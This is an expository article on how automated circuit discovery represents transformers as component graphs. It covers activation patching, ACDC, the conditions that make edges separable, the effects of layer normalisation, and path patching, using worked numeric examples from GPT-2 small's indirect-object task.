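# Component-graph assumptions in automated circuit discovery

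## Circuits, patching and the residual stream

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the small part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a trained network's weights and internal values to work out what algorithm the network carries out. The standard methods represent the network as a graph, whose nodes are pieces of the network and whose edges are the values that one piece passes to another, and then search for the few edges that matter for the behaviour. Researchers developed these methods on transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, and especially on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards.

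### The forward pass of a transformer

A forward pass is one run of a model from input to output. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. The resulting vectors go through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small), each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

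Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so what travels up the stack at every token position is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Write $x_0$ for the embedding, $h_{k,j}$ for the output of attention head $j$ in layer $k$, and $m_k$ for the output of that layer's MLP. The stream after layer $L$ is then

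$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j h_{k,j} + m_k\Big).$$

No weights or non-linear functions act on the residual stream between additions. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since even ResNets, the closest relatives of transformers in wide use, have non-linear functions on the stream or at the points where a layer reads it. In a transformer, whatever a component in layer 2 added is therefore still present as a separate term when layer 9 reads the stream, though a component in between may have added a vector that cancels it.

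An attention head moves information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer. Every head multiplies the stream vector at each position by three matrices of its own, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. For the output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the keys at $i$ and at all earlier positions, and a softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then forms the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix:

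$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j.$$

An attention head uses queries and keys to determine where information comes from and values to determine what that information is. The original transformer paper presented the heads of a layer as one block, with their results concatenated and multiplied by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately, multiplying its result by its own slice of the matrix, and adding up the outputs. Without this equivalence, there would be little reason to treat a single head as a unit.

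The MLP works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a wide hidden layer of neurons with a non-linear function. Before an attention layer or an MLP reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the vector's entries and divides them by a measure of their spread. That divisor depends on the whole vector, so treating the stream as a sum of independent terms is only approximately right. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis, arguing that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling that varies with the input. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

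### Circuits and the IOI task

A component graph represents a model as nodes and edges. The nodes are components, usually attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the values that one component passes to another. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each component has an edge to every later component that reads the stream, however many layers lie between them. A circuit is a subset of these edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, though some researchers list only the circuit's nodes and leave the edges implied.

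The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

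One can solve the task by collecting the names, dropping any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues' proposed circuit matches this procedure fairly closely. It consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" put most of their attention weight on the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. "S-inhibition heads" carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the "name mover heads" so that these give little weight to "John". The name movers then copy the name to which they give most weight, which is now "Mary". Other heads push the output away from the right answer, and the researchers can only guess that this helps avoid a high loss when the model is wrong.

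### Patching

Nobody can read such a circuit off the weights directly. The main experimental tool is patching, which means replacing an internal value of one run of the model with the corresponding value of another run and measuring the change in the output. It needs two prompts. The clean run is the forward pass on the prompt under study, and the corrupted run is the forward pass on an altered prompt that supplies the replacement values. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make the altered IOI prompt by changing one name:

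- clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

Suppose an experimenter wants to test head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves that head's output. The experimenter then runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the head's output with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. On the corrupted prompt a name mover should copy "John", so the patch should shift the prediction away from "Mary". If it does, the head's output depends on which name the sentence repeats. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, because otherwise a value in one run has no obvious counterpart in the other.

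One can also patch clean values into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and the version above noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. If a component C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone does no harm because B is sufficient, while denoising either one restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both.

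Real models contain the second pattern. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main name mover heads of GPT-2 small, other heads took over and the measured preference for the right name fell by only 5%. From that number alone, an experimenter would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching and ACDC, two methods that later work builds on, both run in the noising direction, so they can also miss components that have backups.

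A patch also reveals nothing about information that the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda describe several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence. Replacing the names with other names in the same pattern exposes the components that represent the names. Repeating the other name in the second clause, as in the Mary and John pair above, changes both the indirect object and that name's position in the sentence, so it exposes components that track either. Putting a third name in the second clause, so that no name occurs twice, exposes the components that register the duplication. These experiments can identify different sets of important components in the same model on what looks like the same task.

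The choice of corruption can change which heads patching identifies. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the known IOI heads by patching the output of one head at a time over 500 prompts. They compared name replacement with a cruder corruption, adding random noise to the embedding of the repeated name, and the two methods picked out different sets of heads. Both missed most of the name movers, and name replacement found one of the three. Zhang and Nanda conclude that a fuller account of the circuit needs manual inspection and path patching, which alters a route between components instead of a component's whole output.

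### What to measure and what to put in

For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". Zhang and Nanda rescale the measure so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run:

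$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

With made-up values of 3.5 for the clean run, −3.5 for the corrupted run and 0 for the patched run, the score is 0.5.

The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. If $P$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens on the clean prompt and $Q$ is the distribution after patching, then

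$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that introduced ACDC, found it the least flawed of the measures they tried. It needs no choice of a right and a wrong token, and a circuit cannot beat the full model on it. The logit difference has no such ceiling. In one run of an early ACDC variant that maximised it, the value for the shrinking graph was at times as low as 1.5 and at times as high as 5.0, while the IOI circuit has a value of 3.55.

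The measures also differ in how they treat heads that work against the right answer. Patching out such a head raises the logit difference, so a single patching experiment shows its effect clearly. But a search that keeps only what raises the logit difference will discard these heads, as happened in the IOI runs of Conmy and colleagues. With the KL divergence, the search recovered them only at very small edge-removal thresholds.

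To test a finished circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and use the same measures to check how closely the patched model reproduces the full model's behaviour. This property is called faithfulness.

Patching also requires choosing a replacement value. Zero replacement sets the component's value to zero, mean replacement inserts its average over a set of prompts, and resample replacement inserts its value from a run on another prompt, as in the Mary and John example.

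Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they replaced component outputs with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, and they suspect that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They used means instead, averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, because both zeros and means can push the model into states that no real input produces. But no option works best in every case. On two tiny transformers whose algorithm was known in advance, ACDC did badly with resampled values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

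### Who chooses the graph

Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow in three steps that earlier circuit studies had followed without naming it.

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a measure.
2. Choose the level of detail, which fixes the graph. The nodes may be whole heads and MLPs, or the separate query, key and value inputs of each head, or single neurons, and each of these may or may not get a separate copy for every token position.
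3. Patch over and over, and prune away whatever turns out not to matter.

In the "greater-than" task, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. For this task, ACDC cut a graph of about 32,000 edges down to 68, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC automates only the pruning, and Conmy and colleagues concede that it does not fully automate even that, since it misses some kinds of component and is sensitive to its settings. A practitioner still picks the behaviour and, in the paper's words, "specifies a computational graph". Conmy and colleagues say that the connections in the graph have to be faithful to the model's computation, but that there is more than one way to draw them that meets this requirement.

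The choice of units also affects the results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models, once with heads and MLPs as the units and once with single MLP neurons. The circuits made of heads and MLPs were stable from one example to the next, but knocking out a task's own circuit reduced accuracy only slightly more than knocking out another task's circuit, by 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under the other. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed heavily from example to example.

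A graph of heads and MLPs looks natural for GPT-2 small, at least, because each component runs once per forward pass, in a fixed order, and adds its output to a single residual stream. The question is what must be true of a model for such a graph to make sense, and what happens to the methods when it is not true.

Developers now train large language models that break parts of this picture. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, study transformers that apply the same layers several times. Z.ai's flagship model, GLM-5.4, runs 28 of its layers twice, according to Inc. Russia. In the open model Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers keep a running memory of the text, much as state-space models do, according to Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several residual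 streams (four, according to Sebastian Raschka), where GPT-2 has one.

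## How the graph of heads and MLPs is built, and what makes its edges separable

The edges of a component graph come from writing the residual stream out as a sum. Number the components of GPT-2 small in the order in which they run, starting with 0 for the embedding, and let $o_i$ be the vector that component $i$ adds to the stream. Component $j$ then receives

$$\mathrm{in}_j = \sum_{i \in P(j)} o_i,$$

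where $P(j)$ contains the embedding and every component that has added its output by the time $j$ reads the stream. Each term of this sum is one edge. The edge from $i$ to $j$ carries $o_i$, and an experimenter patches it by subtracting that vector from the input of $j$ and adding the sender's output from the corrupted run, $o'_i$:

$$\mathrm{in}_j^{\text{patched}} = \mathrm{in}_j - o_i + o'_i.$$

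Suppose the stream has only two entries. An MLP reads the sum of the embedding (1, 0), the output of head A (2, 1) and the output of head B (0, −1), which is (3, 0). On the corrupted prompt, A's output is (−1, 1). Patching the edge from A to the MLP changes the MLP's input to (3, 0) − (2, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0). Every other component that reads A still receives (2, 1), whereas patching A's whole output would send (−1, 1) to all of them. The edge is separable because we can replace A's contribution to the MLP's input without changing the contributions of the embedding and B.

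The same rule covers any number of patches at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give each edge a number $c_{ij}$, which is 1 if the edge stays as it is and 0 if the experimenter patches it, and set the input of $j$ to

$$\mathrm{in}_j = \sum_{i \in P(j)} \big( c_{ij}\, o_i + (1 - c_{ij})\, o'_i \big).$$

In this formula, the corrupted output $o'_i$ comes from a saved run on the corrupted prompt and never changes. But $o_i$ is the sender's output in the current forward pass. Patches further upstream may already have altered it, so it may differ from the sender's output in an unpatched clean run.

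### Edges in the algebra and not in the code

These edges do not appear in GPT-2's code, which keeps a single running total at each token position. Once a head has added its output to the total, there is no record of which part came from that head. Conmy and colleagues describe this as dynamic programming, because the running total avoids summing all the earlier outputs again for every component that reads them. To patch one edge, interpretability software has to store each output separately and rebuild the receiver's input. Two researchers who studied how a four-layer model completes Python docstrings proposed a circuit with fewer than 40 edges, but they could test only its heads because they did not yet have a tool for editing edges.

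The component graph is thus one way to write the model's computation, and others are equally correct. *VISIT* (2023) represents GPT-2 as a chain. Each transformer block has its own small graph, and one edge joins its output to the input of the next block. In this chain, layer 2's contribution to layer 9 passes through the six blocks in between. In the additive graph, layer 2 also has a direct edge to layer 9.

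Conmy and colleagues had this kind of choice in mind when they remarked that faithfulness to the computation does not fully fix the connectivity. The choice matters because connectivity defines which effects count as direct. Whether a head in layer 2 acts directly on a head in layer 9 depends on the graph. Researchers prefer the additive graph because it lets them change what one component receives from another while keeping the rest of the stream fixed. The chain has no edge that allows this.

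### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

An attention head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, and the usual graph gives it a separate input for each. An experimenter can then test, for instance, whether an S-inhibition head affects a name mover through the name mover's queries, without disturbing the values that the name mover copies.

When the heads of layer $k$ read the stream, it contains the embedding and 13 outputs (12 heads and one MLP) from each of the $k-1$ earlier layers. With 12 heads and three inputs per head, the number of edges into heads is

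$$36 \sum_{k=1}^{12} \big(1 + 13(k-1)\big) = 36 \times 870 = 31{,}320.$$

The MLP of layer $k$ has one input, but it runs after the heads of its own layer and so has 12 more senders than they do:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{12} \big(1 + 13(k-1) + 12\big) = 13 \times 78 = 1{,}014.$$

The output node receives an edge from every earlier node, which gives 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 edges. The total is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491 edges.

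Hanna and colleagues give the same total, 32,491, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reaches it by grouping the edges differently: 28,512 run between two heads, 3,744 join a head to the embedding or an MLP, 78 run among the embedding and the MLPs, and 157 lead to the output. Conmy and colleagues round the number to 32,000 in their abstract, but one of their figure captions gives 32,923. The 432 additional edges are three for each of the 144 heads, because their software treats a head's query, key and value as separate nodes and joins each to the head's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls these edges placeholders, since cutting one amounts to ablating the whole head. They add to the count without adding anything to test separately, so a circuit's size as a percentage of the graph depends partly on whether they are counted.

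### The five graph conditions

Circuit papers tend to state their assumptions about the graph in passing. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) "view language models as directed, acyclic graphs" in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which introduced edge attribution patching. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), who search for circuits in image models, write in *Seeing Through Circuits* that they assume an additive residual stream. Patching edges one at a time requires five conditions: acyclic order, one use per node, additive inputs, fixed wiring and matching runs.

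*Acyclic order* means that one can list the nodes so that every edge runs from an earlier node to a later one. A patched forward pass needs this order because it has to compute each sender before its receiver. If head A and an MLP each read the other's output, neither could be computed first. An experimenter also couldn't patch the edge from A to the MLP without affecting A, because the change in the MLP's output would feed back into A.

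A network with feedback runs by going round its loop several times. This breaks the condition of *one use per node*, which requires each node to stand for a single run of its component, with a single output. A network without a loop can also break this condition. For example, a network might pass two sentences through the same encoder and then compare the results. The encoder runs twice and produces, say, 3 for one sentence and 5 for the other. If the graph has only one encoder node, it is unclear which output to replace and what to replace it with. Drawing two encoder nodes solves the problem in this case.

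GPT-2 partly resembles this case because every head runs at every token position. The standard graph treats a head's outputs at all positions as one array and patches them together. This creates no loop, because no head reads its own output at another position. Each position can also have its own nodes, but *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts almost 600,000 edges in such a graph for GPT-2 small on IOI sentences.

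With *additive inputs*, a node's input is the sum of what its edges contribute. A gated input is not additive, because it is the product of a gate value $g$ and a signal $v$. Suppose $g=2$ and $v=3$ on the clean prompt, and $g'=0$ and $v'=1$ on the corrupted one. The clean input is 6. Replacing the gate value should make it 0 × 3 = 0, but the patch formula gives 6 − 2 + 0 = 4, which is not the product of any gate value and signal in the example. The edges are not separable either, because changing $v$ has no effect when the gate is 0.

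Attention contains many such products, and the component graph keeps them inside the head. Each of the head's three inputs is a plain sum, regardless of what the head then computes from the inputs. One could draw the gate above as a graph in the same way, by making the multiplication a node with two separate inputs.

*Fixed wiring* requires the same connections on every prompt. If a layer has two MLPs and a router that sends each token to one of them, a token might go to the first MLP on the clean prompt and the second on the corrupted prompt. The first MLP then has no output for that token on the corrupted prompt, so there is no value to patch into its edge. Patching in a zero would confuse a change in what the MLP computes with a change in whether it runs. GPT-2's connections between components are fixed, although its attention weights, and therefore the routes between token positions,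 vary from prompt to prompt. Every head runs and adds a vector to the residual stream, even on prompts where it isn't useful.

The last condition, *matching runs*, depends on the pair of prompts as much as on the model. Every value in the clean run needs a counterpart in the corrupted run that plays the same role. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* gives the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts every later token by one position, so patching by position replaces the value at "city" with the value at "a", and the value at "in" with the value at "city". If the output changes, the experimenter cannot tell whether the negation or the misalignment caused it.

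Padding the shorter prompt makes the lengths equal but does not align the positions. The same paper patched with values from randomly chosen prompts of the same task. The damage was fairly low on greater-than, where all prompts follow one template, and fairly high on IOI, where the templates differ in structure and two sentences can differ at nearly every position. The paper avoids using a second prompt by training a single constant vector for each component, chosen to do as little damage as possible, and inserting it at every position after the first. This removes the need for parallel prompts, but it adds an optimisation step, and the replacement value may be one that no real prompt produces.

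Matching the length of the clean and corrupted inputs is easier with images, because both pictures contain the same number of patches. Choosing what the corrupted picture should contain is harder. Żukowska and colleagues cut the object out of the photograph and use another model to paint in a plausible background, so that the two pictures differ in little besides the object.

Patching can also miss a component when the two prompts are too similar. Prompts of the same length have the same position vectors, so a component that uses only position has the same output in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had this problem with their two tiny transformers with known algorithms, and had to randomise the position vectors of the corrupted prompts before patching could detect such components.

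### Layer normalisation rescales the whole sum

GPT-2 small meets the five conditions only because the graph is defined to include layer normalisation in the receiving node. The experimenter therefore patches the edge before normalisation, while the contributions still add up. Normalisation breaks this additivity because its divisor depends on all the terms of the stream at once.

A toy version of normalisation, which divides a vector by its length, shows the problem. If head A sends (3, 0) and head B sends (0, 4), their sum (3, 4) has length 5, so the receiver gets (0.6, 0.8). If we then replace A's vector with (0, 0), the sum becomes (0, 4), which has length 4, and the receiver gets (0, 1). B's edge still carries (0, 4), but its contribution to the normalised input has risen from 0.8 to 1. The measured effect of patching A's edge therefore includes this change in B's contribution.

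The non-linear functions inside an MLP and the softmax inside a head also keep effects from adding up, as expected, since these functions are what the component is for. Normalisation is easier to overlook. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how the rest of a model makes up for a component that an experimenter removes. They remark that interpretability work often treats normalisation as a technicality to approximate or ignore, and they measured how much it matters.

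Their cleanest test uses Pythia-160M, a small open model. In the Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so a head in the last layer has only one edge, to the output. If the output changes less than the loss of that head would predict, only the final normalisation can be responsible. Let $S$ be the divisor before the head's output is gone and $S'$ the divisor afterwards, and let $\Delta DE$ be the change in the head's direct effect, meaning the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda derive

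$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

In a made-up example with modest numbers, the logit is 15, a head contributed 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so more than half of the head's contribution seems to have been unnecessary, even though no other component has replaced any of it.

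The divisor does tend to shrink when a head's output is replaced. Rushing and Nanda studied one last-layer head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of a million tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing its output with a value from another text lowered the divisor on about 91% of these tokens, mean replacement on about 99%, and zero replacement on all of them. They suggest that the output of a head that strongly supports the right answer usually points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the whole vector. With another head in that layer, zero replacement sometimes raised the correct logit even where the head had been helping. They picked both heads because they show the effect well. More broadly, they estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

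An edge into the output can therefore look weaker than it is, and the bias depends on the replacement value. One response is to freeze the divisor at its clean value, which makes normalisation linear, so that contributions add up both before and after it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this on GPT-2 small when searching for backups of the name mover heads. The known backup heads kept about 81% of the growth they showed without freezing, so most of that growth was not caused by the divisor changing. Freezing also helped the search separate these heads from the others, raising its AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking) from 0.941 to 0.983.

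A model with a frozen divisor, however, is not quite the model under study. If the experimenter patches every edge but keeps the divisor at its clean value, the components receive corrupted inputs on the wrong scale, and the output differs from that of the corrupted run.

### Small changes of design that alter the edges

The parallel layers of Pythia also change the graph. In GPT-2, the heads of a layer have edges to the MLP of the same layer. In a parallel layer, the heads and the MLP both read the stream as it was when the layer began, so these edges do not exist. A parallel model with GPT-2 small's dimensions would have 12 fewer edges per layer, or 144 fewer in total, leaving 32,347. Software that assumes the GPT-2 layout would still include those 144 edges, and patching them would give the MLP an input that the model can never produce.

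Some models, such as Gemma 2, also normalise the output of an attention layer or MLP before adding it to the stream. This causes no problem for an MLP, because we can treat the normalisation as the sender's last step and let the edge carry the normalised vector. It is harder to handle in an attention layer, where the normalisation acts on the sum of all the heads' outputs. If A and B in the toy example above are two heads of such a layer, changing A's raw output changes what B adds to the stream.

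The graph can either have one node for the whole attention layer and no longer treat each head as a separate unit, or keep the heads and let each edge carry the head's output divided by the layer's divisor in that run. In the second case, the values are additive, and one can patch each separately. But the value on A's edge then depends partly on the other heads in its layer, so a difference between A's clean and corrupted values does not prove that A itself computed anything different.

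### Three checks for a proposed graph

Anyone who draws a graph for an unfamiliar model can test it before searching for circuits.

1. At every node, the values on the incoming edges add up to the input that the real model computes there.
2. With no edge patched, the graph returns the clean output.
3. With every edge patched, the graph returns the corrupted output.

Hanna and colleagues note that their formula satisfies the second and third checks. It reproduces the clean run when all edges are in the circuit and the corrupted run when none are. How much the checks reveal depends on how the software implements patching.

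The first check catches omissions. For example, GPT-2 adds a constant bias vector after each attention layer that belongs to no particular head, so the head outputs don't add up to the real sum unless the graph includes the bias. If the software rebuilds each input from the listed edges, an omission also makes the second check fail. If it starts from the real stream and only subtracts and adds, as in the first patch formula, the second check passes even if something was omitted, because the software changes nothing when there is nothing to patch.

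The third check can also miss omissions. Suppose the graph has every edge into an MLP but lacks the edge from that MLP to the output. When the experimenter patches every listed edge, the MLP receives fully corrupted inputs and computes its corrupted output by itself. Software that only subtracts and adds lets this value reach the model's output, so the result is correct even though an edge is missing. The third check does expose clean information that enters by a route outside the graph, such as a frozen divisor or a stored memory.

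Running the third check at every node is also better than running it at the output alone. When all the output node's edges are patched, it reads saved corrupted values, so it would produce the right result even if everything upstream were wrong. Comparing each component's recomputed output with its saved one catches those upstream errors.

A graph that passes all three checks represents the clean and the corrupted computation correctly, but other graphs may do so too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe three equivalent graphs of the same transformer: the plain residual network, the graph with edges between all pairs of components, and a tree with a separate copy for every path. Żukowska and colleagues add another, in which all the heads of a layer share one input node. This divides the number of edges by roughly the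 number of heads in a layer. A model with GPT-2 small's dimensions would have 2,041 edges instead of 32,491 and would still compute the same functions.

We can make as many new graphs that pass the checks as we like by splitting edges. For example, head A's output of (2, 1) equals (5, −3) + (−3, 4), so we can replace A's edge with two edges that carry these pieces. The new graph will pass as long as we also split the corrupted output into two pieces. The checks therefore give no reason to prefer one edge over two, or this split over any other.

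The checks also don't cover the cases that circuit discovery depends on. They test the graph with no edges patched and with all of them patched, and in both cases every component receives an input that a real prompt produced. A candidate circuit patches only some edges, so its components receive a mixture of clean and corrupted terms that may not correspond to any prompt. Two graphs that give the same results in both tests can still allow different mixtures. In the graph of Żukowska and colleagues, for example, no experiment can send a corrupted value to one head of a layer and the clean value to its neighbour.

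## Path patching: testing a route through the graph

While searching for the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues designed path patching to measure how one attention head affects another. In each experiment, the sender is one attention head, and the receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the residual stream at the end of the model.

### Four forward passes

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
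2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the outputs again.
3. Run it on the clean prompt a second time, but give the sender its corrupted output and freeze every other head at its clean output. Recompute the MLPs and layer norms from whatever reaches them, and record the value that arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and compute everything after that as usual. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the path.

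The freezing in the third pass blocks routes through other heads. Without it, a change in the sender could alter a head in between, which could then alter the receiver. The fourth pass freezes nothing, so the receiver's new value can affect the output by any later route. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence template for the corrupted prompts but used three unrelated names, and averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs.

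"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output. With the end of the residual stream as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, lowered the logit difference most (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). With the name movers' queries as the receiver, patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-inhibition heads, had the largest effect. Using the values of the S-inhibition heads as the receiver identified four more heads, two of which are duplicate token heads. Each step tests only 144 senders, so the search is feasible by hand.

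### Routes through MLPs

The third pass recomputes the MLPs, so a head's effect on a receiver includes every route between them that goes only through MLPs. Suppose the stream is a single number. The embedding is 1, the sender's output is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and an MLP between sender and receiver adds minus half of what it reads. In the clean run, the MLP reads 3 and adds −1.5, so the receiver reads 1.5. In the third pass, the MLP reads 1 and adds −0.5, so the receiver reads 0.5, a drop of 1. ACDC, which removes direct edges, would leave the MLP's output at −1.5, so the receiver would read −0.5, a drop of 2.

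In GPT-2 small, two MLPs lie between head 7.3 and head 9.9. A path from one head to the other can use or skip each MLP, so Wang and colleagues' single "path" covers four routes, including the direct edge. Eight MLPs lie between head 0.1, a duplicate token head, and S-inhibition head 8.6, which makes 256 routes.

The paper aims to explain the heads and leaves the MLPs for later work. Knocking out any single MLP except the first did little harm to the model's performance on the task, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do it. An arrow between two heads in the paper's diagram may therefore stand for much computation that the diagram leaves out.

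This would be a poor choice for a task that depends mainly on the MLPs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, made the MLPs separate nodes when they studied the greater-than task. Their corrupted prompts were the same sentences with a start year ending in 01. The MLPs of layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. To test what the layer-10 heads contribute through that layer's MLP, they patched two paths at once, one from the MLP directly to the logits and one from the MLP through the layer-11 MLP to the logits. When only the paths in their final circuit received the clean prompt, the model kept 89.5% of its original preference for valid years.

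The term "path patching" now covers both patching a single edge and patching several routes between components at once. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as replacing the value on a single edge and describes ACDC as repeated path patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes the difference explicit by defining path patching with sets of senders, receivers and frozen variables. Wang and colleagues freeze the other heads but not the MLPs, so the patch can also take effect through the MLPs. Freezing the MLPs as well leaves only the direct edge.

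### Any set of paths in any acyclic graph

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) generalised the method from one sender and one receiver to any set of paths from input to output. In the paper, a hypothesis consists of a graph, a set of paths that supposedly matter, a distribution of clean and corrupted input pairs, and a measure of how much two outputs differ. The experimenter feeds the clean input to the paths in the set and the corrupted input to all other paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output does not change.

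Their running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each with a skip connection that adds its input to its output. If $A(x) = f_0(x) + x$, the network computes $G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$. Writing this out in full and giving each occurrence of the input its own label yields

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

There are four paths. The input $x_0$ skips both layers, $x_1$ passes through $f_0$ only, $x_2$ through $f_1$ only, and $x_3$ through both. When all four labels have the same value, $G_T$ equals $G$.

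The same step on the graph is called treeification. Wherever several nodes read the same value, the procedure gives each node its own copy of the part of the graph that produced the value. The result is a tree in which every copy of the input reaches the output by exactly one path. There are now two copies of $f_0$, which can have different outputs in the same experiment.

Let $f_0$ double its input and $f_1$ square it, and let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. The clean output is $(2 + 1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, we corrupt only $x_3$. The output becomes $(0 + 1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 4$, so the path matters. Replacing the output of $f_0$ everywhere would give 2, but this would combine its effect through $f_1$ with its direct effect on the output.

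A circuit defined by a set of edges is a special case of one defined by a set of paths. Patching a set of edges sends the corrupted input along exactly those paths that contain at least one of the edges. But not every set of paths corresponds to a set of edges. Suppose heads A and B feed an MLP, which feeds heads C and D, and the claim is that only the routes A–MLP–C and B–MLP–D matter. Keeping these two routes means keeping all four edges, which also keeps A–MLP–D and B–MLP–C. Path patching can test the claim because it runs the MLP twice, once for C with B's contribution corrupted and once for D with A's contribution corrupted.

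All the unimportant paths receive the same corrupted input, partly because paths can cancel. If $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$ on the data, then $f_0(x) + x$ is close to zero, and corrupting both terms with the same input changes almost nothing. With two different corrupted inputs, the terms would not cancel, and the pair of paths would look important even though it has no joint effect. Sharing the input also lets the software compute $f_0$ on it once and reuse the result.

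### Scoring a hypothesis

Write $x_r$ for the clean input, $x_c$ for the corrupted one and $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ for the output when only the paths in hypothesis $H$ receive $x_r$. With $\delta$ as the measure of difference, the average unexplained effect is

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big].$$

A perfect hypothesis has an AUE of zero. For a scale, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide by the average total effect (ATE), which is the value that AUE takes when every path receives the corrupted input:

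$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}(H)}.$$

In the example with doubling and squaring, the unexplained effect is 12 − 4 = 8 and the total effect is 12 − 0 = 12, so the hypothesis explains a third of the total effect. The score can be negative, since a bad mixture of inputs may move the output further than corrupting everything would.

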